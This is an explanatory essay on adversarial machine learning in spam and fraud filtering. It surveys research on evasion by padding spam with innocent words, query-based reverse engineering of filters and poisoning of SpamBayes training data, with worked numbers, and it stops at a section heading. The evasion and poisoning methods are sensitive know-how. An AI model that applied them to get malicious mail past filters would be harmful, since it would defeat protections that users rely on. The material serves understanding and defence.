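# Why spam filtering and fraud detection stay hard for machine learning

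## What makes a prediction task tractable, and what an adversary changes

Spam filters automatically separate unsolicited bulk messages from the mail people want. In fraud detection, a bank or card company tries to identify payments initiated by thieves or swindlers. Both jobs are too large for people to do by reading each item, and the firms that do them rely heavily on machine learning, in which a program learns its decision rule from past examples instead of following one a programmer wrote.

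Machine learning has done well on many classification problems, such as labelling photographs and reading medical scans. Unlike most of these problems, spam and fraud involve opponents who adapt. Spammers and fraudsters lose money when the program judges correctly, so they find out what it catches and change their methods.

### Learning from labelled examples

The usual method is supervised learning. A developer starts with a collection of inputs, each paired with its correct output. For a spam filter, the input is a message and the output is one of two classes, spam or legitimate. The program turns each message into a list of measurable properties called features, such as the words in it, the sender's address and the number of links. A training algorithm then searches for a rule, called a classifier, that predicts the class from the features with as few mistakes as possible. *Adversarial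 Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide to terminology from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes this as minimising a loss function, a number that grows as the rule's predictions get worse. It calls the fitting period the training stage, and the period when the classifier judges new, unlabelled inputs the deployment stage.

A classifier can score well on its training pairs by memorising them, so developers keep some pairs back for testing. The error rate on these held-out pairs estimates the error rate on future cases. This estimate relies on the training pairs, held-out pairs and future cases all being independent draws from the same distribution P(x, y), which gives the probability of meeting a case with features x and class y. If they are, a filter that misjudges 1% of ten thousand held-out messages will misjudge about 1% of next month's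 mail. If P changes in the meantime, the held-out error rate still describes the old mail but may not match the error rate on the new mail.

### The criteria of 2017

In *What can machine learning do?* (*Science*, 2017), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell set out eight criteria for identifying tasks that suit machine learning. They wanted to know which parts of which jobs a machine could take over.

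Five of their criteria bear on spam and fraud. The task should map well-defined inputs to well-defined outputs, as when a lender predicts from an application whether the borrower will default. Large sets of input-output pairs should exist or be possible to create, and they should include every input that matters, since a program cannot find a pattern in something nobody recorded. The task should have a definable goal and provide clear feedback on performance against it. Users should be able to tolerate some error, because a statistical rule is rarely right every time. Finally, the relation the program learns should not change rapidly.

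Their example of skin cancer shows how these conditions work together. The input is a doctor's photograph of a lesion, and the output is a laboratory's later finding, from a biopsy, of whether the tissue was cancerous. That finding does not depend on what anyone thought of the photograph. A program that learned from dermatologists' opinions would also learn their mistakes. Brynjolfsson and Mitchell allow that it might still outperform each dermatologist by pooling what they all know, but the group's skill could limit it. A program that learns from biopsies is corrected by the laboratory's findings, so it can pick up signs that doctors miss, and Brynjolfsson and Mitchell report that such programs have reached higher diagnostic accuracy than human doctors. The task is also stable, because tumours do not change their appearance in response to the software used to detect them.

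Parts of the 2017 list are out of date. One criterion excluded tasks that need long chains of reasoning over diverse background knowledge, and that limit has largely gone. *Metis AI* (Li, 2026), a paper on where automation stops, counts code generation among the tasks that AI systems now perform reliably, along with translation and the classification of skin lesions. Another criterion excluded tasks that call for a detailed explanation of the decision. Current language models will explain any decision on request, but the explanation may not accurately describe the computation behind it, so this limit has only partly gone. The exclusion of tasks that need physical dexterity is the least outdated. Li still treats physical work as a separate zone but describes the barrier as diminishing.

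The stability criterion differs from the others because it concerns the relation between the training data and the world, and a more capable model does not by itself stop the world from changing. Such a model might need fewer examples to learn a spammer's new trick, which would help a good deal, but it would not prevent spammers from inventing new tricks.

### Two errors with different prices

Tolerance for error is harder to judge in this field than in most, because errors come in two kinds. By convention, "positive" means bad, so a false positive is a legitimate message or payment that the classifier flags, and a false negative is spam or fraud that it lets through.

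Fawcett, in *"In vivo" spam filtering*, an early paper from Hewlett-Packard's research laboratories, explained why nobody should treat missed spam and lost legitimate mail as equal errors. A missed spam message slightly irritates its reader, but a legitimate message that the filter deletes at the server may be important, and it vanishes without trace. He cited the technical head of the filtering company Brightmail, who held that blocking even a small amount of legitimate mail defeats the purpose, since users then go back to reading through their spam folders. A false positive does much less harm if the message goes to a folder for later checking than if the server deletes it. The harm also varies from one user to the next, so the developer may not know how large it is. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, handled this by testing their filters with a penalty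 of 1 for each missed spam message and 10, 100 or 1,000 for each legitimate message lost.

Suppose a false negative has a loss of 1, a false positive has a loss of c, and correct decisions have no loss. If p is the probability that a message is spam, delivering it has an expected loss of p and flagging it has an expected loss of c(1 − p). The filter should flag only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). That threshold is about 0.91 for c = 10, 0.99 for c = 100, and 0.999 for c = 1,000. A high threshold helps the spammer considerably, because a message can look like spam and still be delivered. When c = 1,000, the filter delivers a message that has only about a one in a thousand chance of being legitimate.

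Accuracy alone hides all of this, and Fawcett called it an unrealistic and misleading way to judge a filter. The problem is worse in fraud detection because fraud is rare. If one payment in a thousand were fraudulent, a rule that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Vassilev and colleagues note that anomaly detection in computer security needs very low rates of both false positives and false negatives, which is much harder to achieve than high accuracy.

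### What the adversary can reach

A prediction task is well scoped when its inputs, the actions open to the system and the eventual outcomes are all defined and can be recorded. Skin-cancer diagnosis meets this standard, with a photograph, a decision whether to operate and a laboratory report. Spam filtering seems to meet it too, with a message, a choice between delivering and diverting it, and the recipient's verdict on whether it was welcome. So does card fraud detection, with a payment's amount and merchant, an approval or refusal, and a cardholder who may later dispute the charge. But spam filtering and fraud detection also have an adversary, a person or group that gains when the classifier errs and changes its behaviour to cause errors.

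The adversary writes the input. Fawcett collected examples from the spam of his time, such as "v.ia.g.ra" and words that the sender had split with invisible formatting code, so that a person read "click here" while a simple filter processed only fragments. But Dalvi and colleagues observe that a spammer will not alter a message so much that it no longer helps to sell the product.

The adversary also reacts to the system's decisions. A thief whose payment is refused learns that something about it looked wrong, and a spammer whose message is delivered learns which wording passes. Dalvi and colleagues list fraud among the fields in which perpetrators learn to avoid whatever gave them away before.

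Outcomes are the least visible of the three. A thief has good reason to keep a charge inconspicuous, and a fraud that the cardholder overlooks enters the records as a legitimate payment. Blocking payments also hides outcomes, because a bank that refuses a payment usually never learns whether it was fraudulent. This problem is known as selective labels. Fraud detection has no equivalent of the biopsy, so it has to rely on reports from people who noticed something.

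Researchers sort the resulting attacks by the stage at which they occur. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that a trained classifier misjudges it. In poisoning, the attacker supplies or alters training examples so that the classifier learns a worse rule. Vassilev and colleagues trace the first poisoning attacks to computer security work on automatic worm detection in 2006 and spam classification in 2008. Evasion and poisoning are connected in a working spam filter, because its operators respond to new spam by retraining the model on newer labelled mail, some of which came from spammers. A message that fails as evasion may therefore still have some effect later as training data.

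Neither attack requires access to the classifier's code. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish white-box attackers, who know everything about the system, from black-box attackers, who know almost nothing and can at most submit inputs and observe the responses. They consider black-box attacks more practical. A spammer who opens an account with a mail provider and sends it test messages is roughly a black-box attacker. Widely used learning algorithms also lack the formal proofs of security, under stated conditions, that many cryptographic methods have. Vassilev and colleagues write that defenders adopt countermeasures because the measures appear to work, and that new attack techniques may undo many of them.

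### Change that depends on the classifier

Mail and payments would change even if no one were trying to beat the classifier. Concept drift is the general term for change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and classes, whatever the cause. It can affect the share of each class, P(y); what members of a class look like, P(x | y); or which class a given input belongs to, P(y | x).

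Email shows all three. One archive that Fawcett studied received about 146 spam messages a week in 2002, give or take 55, with a surge that year after many unprotected mail servers came online in Korea and China. In a second set of records, from one person's mailbox, the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. Fawcett calculated that if a false positive is ten times as bad as a false negative, this variation alone covers nearly half of all the conditions under which two filters might be compared, so the better filter one week could be the worse one the next. The vocabulary of spam also changed. The word "christmas" surged late in the year. A flood of advertisements for "Iraq's Most Wanted" playing cards arrived in April 2003 and quickly abated, leaving behind a set of words with little predictive value. The boundary between the classes can move too. *A Systematic Study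 of Online Class Imbalance Learning with Concept Drift* (2017) gives the example of users who start marking as spam a category of mail they used to accept, which changes the correct label for the same messages.

Fawcett also named a separate cause, the "arms race" between spammers and filters. Drift is adversarial when it is a response to the classifier itself. Learning methods for concept drift already existed in 2004, and they let the process that generates the data change over time, but Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that they "do not allow this change to be a function of the classifier itself". In symbols, ordinary drift makes P(x, y) depend on the date, and adversarial drift makes it depend also on C, the classifier in use.

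This dependence on the filter makes spam much harder to predict. A defender who faces ordinary drift can give recent messages more weight, or learn that December resembles last December, and the remaining errors will be more or less random. Spammers deliberately write messages that the filter classifies as legitimate, and keep doing so until the filter changes. A better filter also speeds up the drift, because spammers have no reason to rewrite messages that already get through. The held-out test loses most of its value as a forecast, because the developer runs it before any spammer has encountered the classifier.

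It is hard to tell from the data alone whether a change is adversarial. Fawcett describes a wave of messages asking for help in moving money out of a Nigerian bank account, which declined quickly after the people responsible were arrested. Weekly word counts would have shown certain words becoming less common, just as they would if the senders had rewritten their text to get past a filter. Calling a change adversarial therefore requires some evidence of why the senders changed their behavior.

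Charles Goodhart described the same difficulty in economics in 1975. Writing on British monetary policy, he proposed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities use it to steer the economy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind such breakdowns. In the regressional form, selecting on an imperfect measure also selects its noise. In the extremal form, strong selection can push a system into extreme conditions where the old relation no longer holds. In the causal form, the regulator's own intervention can break the link between measure and goal. In the adversarial form, an agent with different goals can break that link.

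In their simplest model of the adversarial form, a regulator cares about a goal G_R but can observe only a measure, M_R = G_R + X, where X is the error in the measure. An agent with its own goal G_A sees which measure the regulator has chosen and then selects for M_A = G_A · X. If X averages zero and is independent of G_A, then M_A and G_A are uncorrelated over all cases. But the regulator admits only the cases in which M_R is high. Those cases tend to have a large positive X, and among them M_A rises with G_A, so selecting for M_A now serves the agent's goal. For a spam filter, G_R would be how much the recipient wants a message, M_R the filter's score for legitimacy, and X anything that raises the score without making the message more welcome, such as a paragraph of harmless words at the bottom.

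Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes electricity markets that set prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are known. An owner of power plants or lines who understands the program can schedule maintenance to move prices in its own favour, as Enron legally did. Manheim adds that the models inside learning systems often treat an opponent's behaviour as noise or assume that no opponent exists. Developers make the second mistake when they assume that a classifier's data are independent draws from a fixed P.

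### Whether the defender can keep up

Under their criterion of stability, Brynjolfsson and Mitchell say that retraining is typically necessary when the distribution changes, and that its success depends on how fast the distribution changes relative to how fast new training data arrive. They say that spam filters, for example, do a good job of keeping up with spammers, partly because new emails arrive quickly compared with the pace at which spam changes. Elsewhere in the article, they list card fraud detection with dermatology and the game of Go as tasks on which a program with enough training data can outperform the best humans.

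A spam filter's success depends on how quickly the mail provider can learn a new disguise compared with how quickly spammers can replace it. Suppose spammers need two weeks to devise and spread a new disguise. If the provider can gather enough labelled examples in one day, the disguise works for one day in fourteen. If the labels take a month, the provider trains each new model on a disguise the spammers have already dropped, so the filter offers little protection, even though the spammers are just as clever in both cases.

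However, the claim about spam appears only in a parenthesis in the article, with no figures for either rate. The rates also depend on each other, since spammers change faster when filters succeed. New mail arrives unlabelled, so someone has to say which messages were spam. "Keeping up" also doesn't specify who does the work. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues described the only existing remedy as repeatedly rebuilding the classifier by hand in an ad hoc way. They hoped to automate part of this work, but expected that classifiers in such fields would always need regular human intervention.

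Li is more pessimistic in *Metis AI*, which names five characteristics that make a task resist automation even though people do it entirely on computers. One is adversarial co-evolution, in which intelligent agents keep adapting to exploit the system in an unending arms race. The others are irreversible consequences, dependence on human relationships, vague or contested norms, and the need for an accountable person. Li regards these as properties of the tasks rather than of current models, so neither more data nor better architectures will remove them. Li draws support from the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, from Dalvi and colleagues, and from security researcher Ross Anderson's 2001 argument that a defender must guard every point while an attacker needs to find only one gap. For such tasks, Li advises letting people lead and having AI assist them.

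The paper makes a conceptual argument without new measurements, and its position on spam is unclear. It opens with classifying emails as spam as an example of a task that AI handles natively, with clear ground truth, abundant data and low stakes. But it also uses spam to illustrate pure adversarial co-evolution. In that example, AI-generated spam targets a small hobbyist forum, and Li expects the spammers to adapt to every detection method within weeks. Li places fraud detection in the resistant zone because it involves two characteristics, adversaries and irreversibility, although Li says that the most durably resistant tasks show three or more. Li also accepts that individual tasks can leave the zone while the zone itself persists.

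The two spam examples may differ mainly in scale, since a large mail provider has far more labelled messages to learn from than the moderator of a hobby forum. If so, Li's contrast is an instance of the ratio that Brynjolfsson and Mitchell proposed. Li could reply that the adversary affects this ratio by changing faster or by making labels scarcer.

If Brynjolfsson and Mitchell are right, a defender who gets labels quickly should be able to keep both error rates steady for years through routine retraining, even as adversaries change. If Li is right, the rates should hold only as long as people keep redesigning the system, for instance by inventing new features, which Fawcett expected to take most of the effort in spam filtering. The rates might also hold on the cases the defender records while losses build up among unrecorded cases.

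## Word-based spam filters and the spammers who wrote around them

In *A Plan for Spam*, the programmer Paul Graham (2002) proposed identifying spam by its wording. He argued that spammers had got round every other barrier but still had to deliver a message, so they could not get past software that recognised it. His filter counted the words in mail that its user had already sorted. Graham claimed that it missed about 5 in every 1,000 spam messages and blocked no legitimate mail, as Willison (2002) reports in *A plan for spam*. *The Spam-Filtering Accuracy Plateau at 99.9% Accuracy* (Yerazunis, 2004) reports that filters of this kind had become the standard by January 2004 and that most of them levelled off at 99.9% accuracy.

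The weakness of these filters is how they combine evidence from separate words, which let spammers get messages through without changing the sales pitch.

### Adding up the words

Most of these filters used some version of a method called naive Bayes. Training consists of counting how often each word appears in spam and in legitimate mail. The filter then gives each word a weight, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two frequencies. A word found in 4% of spam and 1% of legitimate messages has a weight of ln 4, or about 1.4. A word found in 0.9% of spam and 2% of legitimate messages has a weight of about −0.8. To judge a new message, the filter adds the weights of its words to a starting value that reflects how common spam is overall:

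score = ln [P(spam) / P(legitimate)] + Σ ln [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate)]

The score is the logarithm of the odds that the message is spam, and the filter flags the message when the score exceeds a threshold. If losing a legitimate message is c times as bad as missing a spam, the cut-off probability is c/(1 + c), which corresponds to odds of c, so the threshold is ln c. The threshold is therefore 2.3 for c = 10, 4.6 for c = 100 and 6.9 for c = 1,000.

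The method is "naive" because it treats the words as independent of one another within each class. This assumption is false, since a message containing "credit" is more likely than most to contain "card". But it reduces learning to counting, and the filters worked well anyway.

Suppose a spam message scores 7.6 and the filter's threshold is 4.6. The spammer knows some innocent words that each lower the score by 0.8. Adding three lowers it only to 5.2, but adding four lowers it to 4.4, and the filter delivers the message. The filter counts each word as separate evidence that the message is legitimate, while a person would see an advertisement with four stray words at the bottom.

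The more the filter's owner fears losing legitimate mail, the fewer innocent words a spammer needs. The same message would need seven with c = 10 and one with c = 1,000.

### How spammers responded

In January 2003, John Graham-Cumming told a conference in *The Spammer's Compendium* (2003) that spammers seemed to have noticed programs like POPFile, his free mail sorter, and had started to respond. A year later, *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, by Wittel and Wu, sorted the responses into groups. Some spammers split up words, as in the examples Fawcett collected. Others encoded the text to hide it or replaced letters with similar-looking characters. A third group left the sales pitch unchanged and added either random material or, with more effort, material chosen to resemble legitimate mail.

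Wittel and Wu thought that most of the simpler tricks failed because they left traces found only in spam. Hardly anyone writes "vi@gra" in a legitimate message, so if that spelling appeared in a filter's training data, it is stronger evidence of spam than the correct spelling. Innocent words added to spam are harder to use as evidence because they also appear in mail that people want.

Graham had considered this attack in December 2002 and thought it would fail. He argued that to outweigh the incriminating words, a spammer would need words that are unusually common in the recipient's own legitimate mail, such as friends' names or terms used at work (quoted in Graham-Cumming, 2006, *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?*). These words differ between recipients, and the spammer has no way to find them out. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, complained that machine learning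 had degenerated into the cat-and-mouse game that filter authors like himself thought they had avoided.

Graham's argument rests on what the spammer can know. Research on the question began with a spammer who knows everything.

### A game with full knowledge

Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between two players with separate payoffs. The filter's owner gains 1 point for each message classified correctly and loses points for missed spam and lost legitimate mail. The spammer gains 20 points for each spam delivered and none for each one caught. The spammer also loses points for changing a feature of the message, to represent either effort or damage to the pitch. In the simplest version, the spammer loses 1 point for each added word. The spammer cannot alter legitimate mail.

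Each player tries to maximise its own expected gain. The spammer looks for a disguise, a set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold, with the lowest total cost. When every word costs the same, the spammer adds words in order, starting with the most innocent. When costs differ, the problem is a form of the knapsack problem, which here means choosing items to reach a target value at the least weight. That problem is hard to solve exactly, but Dalvi and colleagues round the scores to whole units and find a close answer quickly. The spammer sends the disguised message if the disguise costs less than the 20 it would earn, and otherwise sends the original. In the example above, the disguise costs 4, so the spammer sends the disguised message.

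The filter's owner moves next, and knows how the spammer chooses. A spammer who wants to add as few words as possible never adds one that isn't needed. The disguised message in the example is now 0.2 below the threshold, and removing any one of its four innocent words would raise its score to 0.6 above it. A message that would be flagged if it lost any one of its innocent words could therefore be disguised spam. An ordinary letter that scores far below the threshold would still pass after losing a single word, so it could not be spam disguised this way.

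For each message x′ that arrives, the adversary-aware filter works out which spam messages x the spammer would have turned into x′. It adds up their probabilities:

P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam), over every x whose cheapest disguise is x′

If the spammer would have sent x′ unchanged, the sum also includes the probability of x′ itself. The filter uses this total instead of the ordinary P(x′ | spam) and compares it with the probability that a legitimate sender wrote x′. The other probabilities stay the same because only spam has changed.

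### The Ling-Spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages from a linguistics mailing list. They simulated three kinds of spammer. The first could add up to 20 words, with a penalty of 1 per word. The second could add up to 200 characters, with a penalty for each character. The third could only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, with a penalty of 1 per replacement. When the filters' penalty for losing a legitimate message was at its lowest value, 10, they missed the following numbers of spam messages out of 481.

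| What the spammer did | Plain naive Bayes | Adversary-aware filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Added words | 481 | 93 |
| Added words, paying by length | 477 | 94 |
| Replaced words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to spam messages cut the share a filter caught from four-fifths to none. A filter designed to anticipate the attack performed almost exactly as well as the original had before it. Replacing words with synonyms did less damage to the plain filter, but the adversary-aware filter recovered less of the loss and still missed about a third of the spam. At a penalty of 1,000, the adversary-aware filter missed 164 messages with added words and 229 with synonyms, while the plain filter missed 481 and 414.

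The adversary-aware filter also lost fewer legitimate messages. Plain naive Bayes lost one or two in every test, while the new filter lost only one in total, in the synonym test at the lowest penalty. Dalvi and colleagues explain that their spammer seldom sends a spam unaltered, so when a message looks like obvious spam and the spammer could easily have disguised it, the filter classes it as probably legitimate.

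That reasoning works against the spammer in the model but is risky against any other. If a spammer could easily disguise a message but doesn't, the formula lets the message through. The missing entry in the table would have measured this risk. Dalvi and colleagues list spammers who play badly among the problems for future work.

The Ling-Spam collection probably also made the attack easier. Its legitimate messages are all about linguistics, so linguistics terms separate them from spam unusually well. A spammer who knows the filter's weights can therefore choose from many words that strongly indicate a legitimate message.

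### When both sides keep moving

The experiment gives each side one move, but Dalvi and colleagues also ran the added-words contest for more than ten rounds. In each round, the spammer trains a naive Bayes model on the current filter's verdicts and finds the fewest added words that would get a message past that model. The filter responds with the adversary-aware rule. A new naive Bayes model, trained on that round's messages and the filter's verdicts, is the basis for the next round.

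The adversary-aware filter did better than plain naive Bayes in every round, but its average utility kept alternating between two values because the same words repeatedly gained and lost their ability to disguise spam.

Suppose that "syntax" is common in the linguists' messages and rare in spam. The spammer adds it to every message. The next model trains on spam full of "syntax", so the word's weight is no longer strongly negative, and the spammer switches to other words. In the following round's mail, "syntax" again appears almost only in legitimate messages, so its weight falls and it becomes a good disguise again. By then, the words that replaced it no longer disguise spam well.

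Part of this pattern arises because each new model learns only from the latest round. A filter that also kept older mail would still learn from the spam containing "syntax", so the word would recover less of its value. A spammer who also remembered earlier rounds could adapt to that filter too. Game theorists would look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Dalvi and colleagues prove that one exists when changing one message into another either carries a one-unit penalty for the spammer or is impossible. Finding it requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither player has. Dalvi and colleagues left the general case open, and later researchers built other models of repeated adaptation.

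### What the game assumes

In this game, the spammer knows the weight of every word in the filter, and each side knows the other's costs. Dalvi and colleagues accept that this is unlikely in practice, but they think each side could make a rough guess. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the training messages. A filter's owner can't count on that if the filter retrains on recent mail.

The least realistic assumption may be that the spammer does not know about the countermove. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, point out that the main game contains only the first two steps of a longer exchange. The spammer responds to the ordinary filter and the filter responds to the spammer, but the spammer never gets to respond to the improved filter. In the worked example, the spammer can defeat the improved filter by adding a fifth innocent word,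 at a cost of 1. The score drops to 1.0 below the threshold, and removing any one of the five words still leaves it 0.2 below. Because no single added word is necessary, the message cannot be a minimum-cost disguise, so the adversary-aware filter treats it as plain naive Bayes would and delivers it.

The repeated game only partly fixes this, because the spammer learns from the improved filter's classifications but still assumes that a naive Bayes model produced them. The Ling-Spam result is therefore good evidence that a filter can undo an attack its designer has predicted exactly, but weak evidence about an opponent who reacts to the prediction.

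### Learning about a filter by sending it mail

*Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) dropped the assumption that the attacker has full knowledge of the filter. Its black-box attacker can only send the filter test messages, called queries, and observe which ones it flags. The attacker starts with one message that the filter flags and one that it delivers, and has a cost function a(x) that measures how much worse each possible message x is than the ideal sales pitch. The attacker wants to find the message with the lowest a(x) that the filter will deliver. Learning the whole filter would make this possible, but the attacker may need to learn much less.

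Lowd and Meek call this problem adversarial classifier reverse engineering, or ACRE. A set of classifiers is ACRE learnable, for a given set of cost functions, if some procedure always finds a lowest-cost delivered message within a limited number of queries. That limit must be polynomial in the number of features and the lengths of the descriptions of the classifier and the two starting messages. The set is ACRE k-learnable if the message found always costs at most k times the minimum.

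The paper's results concern linear classifiers, such as naive Bayes, which add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold. If the features are continuous and the cost of changing each is proportional to the size of the change, an attacker can evade the classifier at a cost as close to the minimum as desired. The attacker only has to change the feature that moves the score most for its cost, and can find it by varying the features one at a time and noting where the classification changes. In the paper's terms, such classifiers are (1 + ε)-learnable for any small ε.

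Words are different because each one is either present or absent. Lowd and Meek prove that, with such features, even deciding whether a given word can ever affect the filter's decision is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. Yet if every word change counts equally, the attacker can still find a message that gets past the filter with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

The attacker treats the delivered message as a heavily edited version of the spam, reverses the edits one by one, and keeps each reversal that still lets the message through the filter. Next, the attacker replaces any two remaining edits with a single new one wherever the message would still get through. When neither step helps, the disguise has at most twice as many edits as the best one. If it had more, some edit in the best disguise would do more to get the spam past the filter than the two weakest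 edits in the attacker's version combined, and the attacker would already have made that swap.

Lowd and Meek tested this attack on filters trained on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, running 1,000 simulations for each set-up. An attacker with a dictionary of 23,000 words got past naive Bayes by changing a median of 23 words. This was about 14% above the minimum, and no run went more than 50% above it. The attack took a median of 261,000 queries. Using a list of only 1,000 common words reduced the median to 25,000, but the attacker had to change more words. These figures leave out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs in which the attacker could not find a usable starting point.

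The guarantee has limits. A polynomial number of queries can still be large, and the theorem assumes that the filter stays fixed while the attacker probes it. The theorem for words also counts every change equally. Li and Vorobeychik criticise cost functions like this because swapping a word for a synonym may take the spammer almost no effort, even though it changes two features by removing one word and adding another. But the result does not depend on the simplicity of word-counting filters. Li and Vorobeychik cite their own 2014 work, which proved that attackers can reverse engineer any classifier learnable in polynomial time, and can do so in polynomial time and to any desired precision.

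### Whose innocent words?

At the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, Graham-Cumming described two attacks on POPFile, a Bayesian spam filter. In the passive attack, he added random words to a short spam without getting any feedback, and the filter delivered only 0.04% of the altered messages. In the active attack, he sent 10,000 variants to a single user, each with a hidden remote image that signalled when the message was opened. He used these signals to train a second Bayesian filter, which identified a small set of words that could get the spam through. He judged the active attack impractical, and a mail program can prevent it by refusing to load remote images.

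The words Graham-Cumming found support Graham's argument. They included "Berkshire" and "Marriott", and a contributor to *spam classification breaker*, a discussion on a Python mailing list, guessed that he had once attended a conference there. Such words would be of little use against anyone else, and an attacker gains nothing by sending thousands of messages to reach one inbox.

A filter shared by many people has the same set of innocent words for all of them. Wittel and Wu noted that such a filter is easier for spammers to attack. Lowd and Meek's Hotmail filters were shared because there were too few labelled messages from each user to train personal ones. In their paper, *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, the attacker looks for a list of innocent words to reuse in any number of messages. They tested a naive Bayes filter and a maximum entropy filter, which also adds up weights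 but sets them to separate spam from legitimate mail as well as possible. The table gives the number of added words needed to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Best list from public texts | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
| First good words found by queries | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Best good words found by queries | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

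The attack in the first row needs no access to the filter. The attacker compares word frequencies in ordinary English, such as old Reuters news stories, with those in a public archive of spam, and picks the words that are most common in ordinary English relative to spam. For the other two, the attacker finds a message that the filter only just flags, adds dictionary words to it one at a time, and lists any that change the filter's decision. Lowd and Meek observe that 100,000 queries are reasonable for getting 10 million messages through, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protects only 1,000 accounts. Graham was right about personal filters, but a large shared filter gives the spammer a common vocabulary to discover and enough recipients to justify the search.

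Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam to both filters, because so many spammers had already used them. Wittel and Wu had earlier tested 1,000 versions of one short spam, each with 100 common English words added. The filter SpamBayes classified 943 of them as legitimate, while another filter, CRM114, caught every one. Graham-Cumming reports the objection that most Bayesian filters rely heavily on headers, the lines recording a message's sender and route, and that the test messages had few of them.

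Choosing between the two Hotmail filters by held-out error rate would have favored the one that was easier to defeat by queries. With both set to flag 10% of legitimate mail, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% less spam than naive Bayes. But adding the word it treated as most innocent provided 63% of the score change that the median blocked spam needed to get through, compared with 13% for the equivalent word in naive Bayes. Lowd and Meek trained another version of the maximum entropy filter with smaller weights, which raised the number of added words needed by 60% to 100%, but it remained more vulnerable than naive Bayes.

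### Retraining, or removing the innocent words

Frequent retraining was the only effective remedy Lowd and Meek found. In a preliminary test, word lists from the query attack that needed fewer queries cut the amount of spam blocked by 63% for naive Bayes and by more than 99% for the maximum entropy filter. They then added 5,000 newer messages to the training data, disguised the spam among them in the same way, and gave the new messages extra weight. After retraining, both filters blocked about as much spam as before the attack, and neither became noticeably worse at catching undisguised spam.

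This test favoured the defender because the new messages came with labels and the spammer kept using the old list after the filter had changed. Lowd and Meek say the benefit depends on whether the filter or the spammer responds faster, and they "assume (and hope!)" it is the filter. Li and Vorobeychik call repeated relearning a weak solution, because evasion tends to be quick and labelling is costly.

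Another remedy, described in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), is a classifier in which no feature can count as evidence that a message is legitimate. Adding words to a spam message can never lower its score, so good-word attacks are impossible even for an attacker who knows the filter completely. The drawback is that innocent words can no longer offset a few suspicious ones in a legitimate message.

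Spammers could still alter or hide the suspicious words, and some of those old methods still seemed to help in 2025. *Measuring Modern Phishing Tactics* (2025) examined 386 phishing emails, which try to trick people into giving up passwords or money, using the open-source filter SpamAssassin. Emails that encoded their text or placed it inside images tended to get lower spam scores, while those with malformed layout code tended to get higher ones. The study covers only one filter, with its rules from a single day in June. It also compares different real emails, so it does not show how the same email would have scored without the trick.

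## Spam filters trained on mail that the spammer supplies

Retraining restored the filters that Lowd and Meek had attacked, but it meant training them on messages the attacker had written. After a filter trains on spam padded with innocent words, it is more likely to mistake honest messages that use those words for spam. A spammer could choose the padding deliberately to cause these mistakes.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's technology policy centre, described Bayesian filters as "trained by the bad guys". It gave the hypothetical example of a spammer who picks a word that is about to become common in real mail, such as "Fahrenheit" just before the release of Michael Moore's film, and scatters it through a batch of spam. Recipients correctly mark the batch as spam, and their filters then block messages about the film. This attack is harder with words that people already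 use often.

Graham-Cumming describes an early test of this idea, in 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to the spam used to train and test a filter. The filter's precision, the share of flagged messages that are spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another. Graham-Cumming also noticed that vendors' opinions about poisoning matched what they sold. Two companies selling non-Bayesian filters said it worked, and one selling a Bayesian filter said it had little effect.

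### How SpamBayes scores a word

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a free filter with more than 700,000 downloads. Nelson extended the experiments in his 2010 doctoral thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

SpamBayes breaks each message into tokens, which are mostly words but also include parts of web addresses and header lines. It gives each token a raw score:

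P = (n_s / N_s) / (n_s / N_s + n_h / N_h)

N_s and N_h are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and n_s and n_h are the numbers of each that contain the token. A token seen once, in spam, would have P = 1, so SpamBayes pulls the scores of rare tokens towards a neutral 0.5. With n = n_s + n_h, the adjusted score is:

q = (0.5 + nP) / (1 + n)

The filter scores a message by taking up to 150 tokens with scores far from 0.5 and combining those token scores, as if the tokens were independent, into a message score between 0 and 1. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if its score is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between.

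Suppose a filter has trained on 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "escrow" appears in ten of the legitimate ones and no spam. Its spam score is 0.05. If an attacker sends 101 messages containing "escrow" and the filter retrains on them as spam, the score rises to 0.90. The same attack on a common word that appears in 2,000 legitimate messages and 500 spam messages would raise its score only from 0.20 to 0.23. The scores of rare words are easy to corrupt because the filter has trained on so few examples of them, although, as Nelson points out, rare words are also less likely to appear in the victim's next message.

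The labels in this attack are correct, so checking them would not stop it. Nelson assumes that the attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and that the victim always trains on the attack messages as spam. Many users retrain on everything they receive, so any sender can add to their training data. Users who retrain only on the filter's mistakes are safer, but Nelson and colleagues note that an attacker may be able to design attack messages that the current filter misclassifies.

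### Ruining the filter or hiding one message

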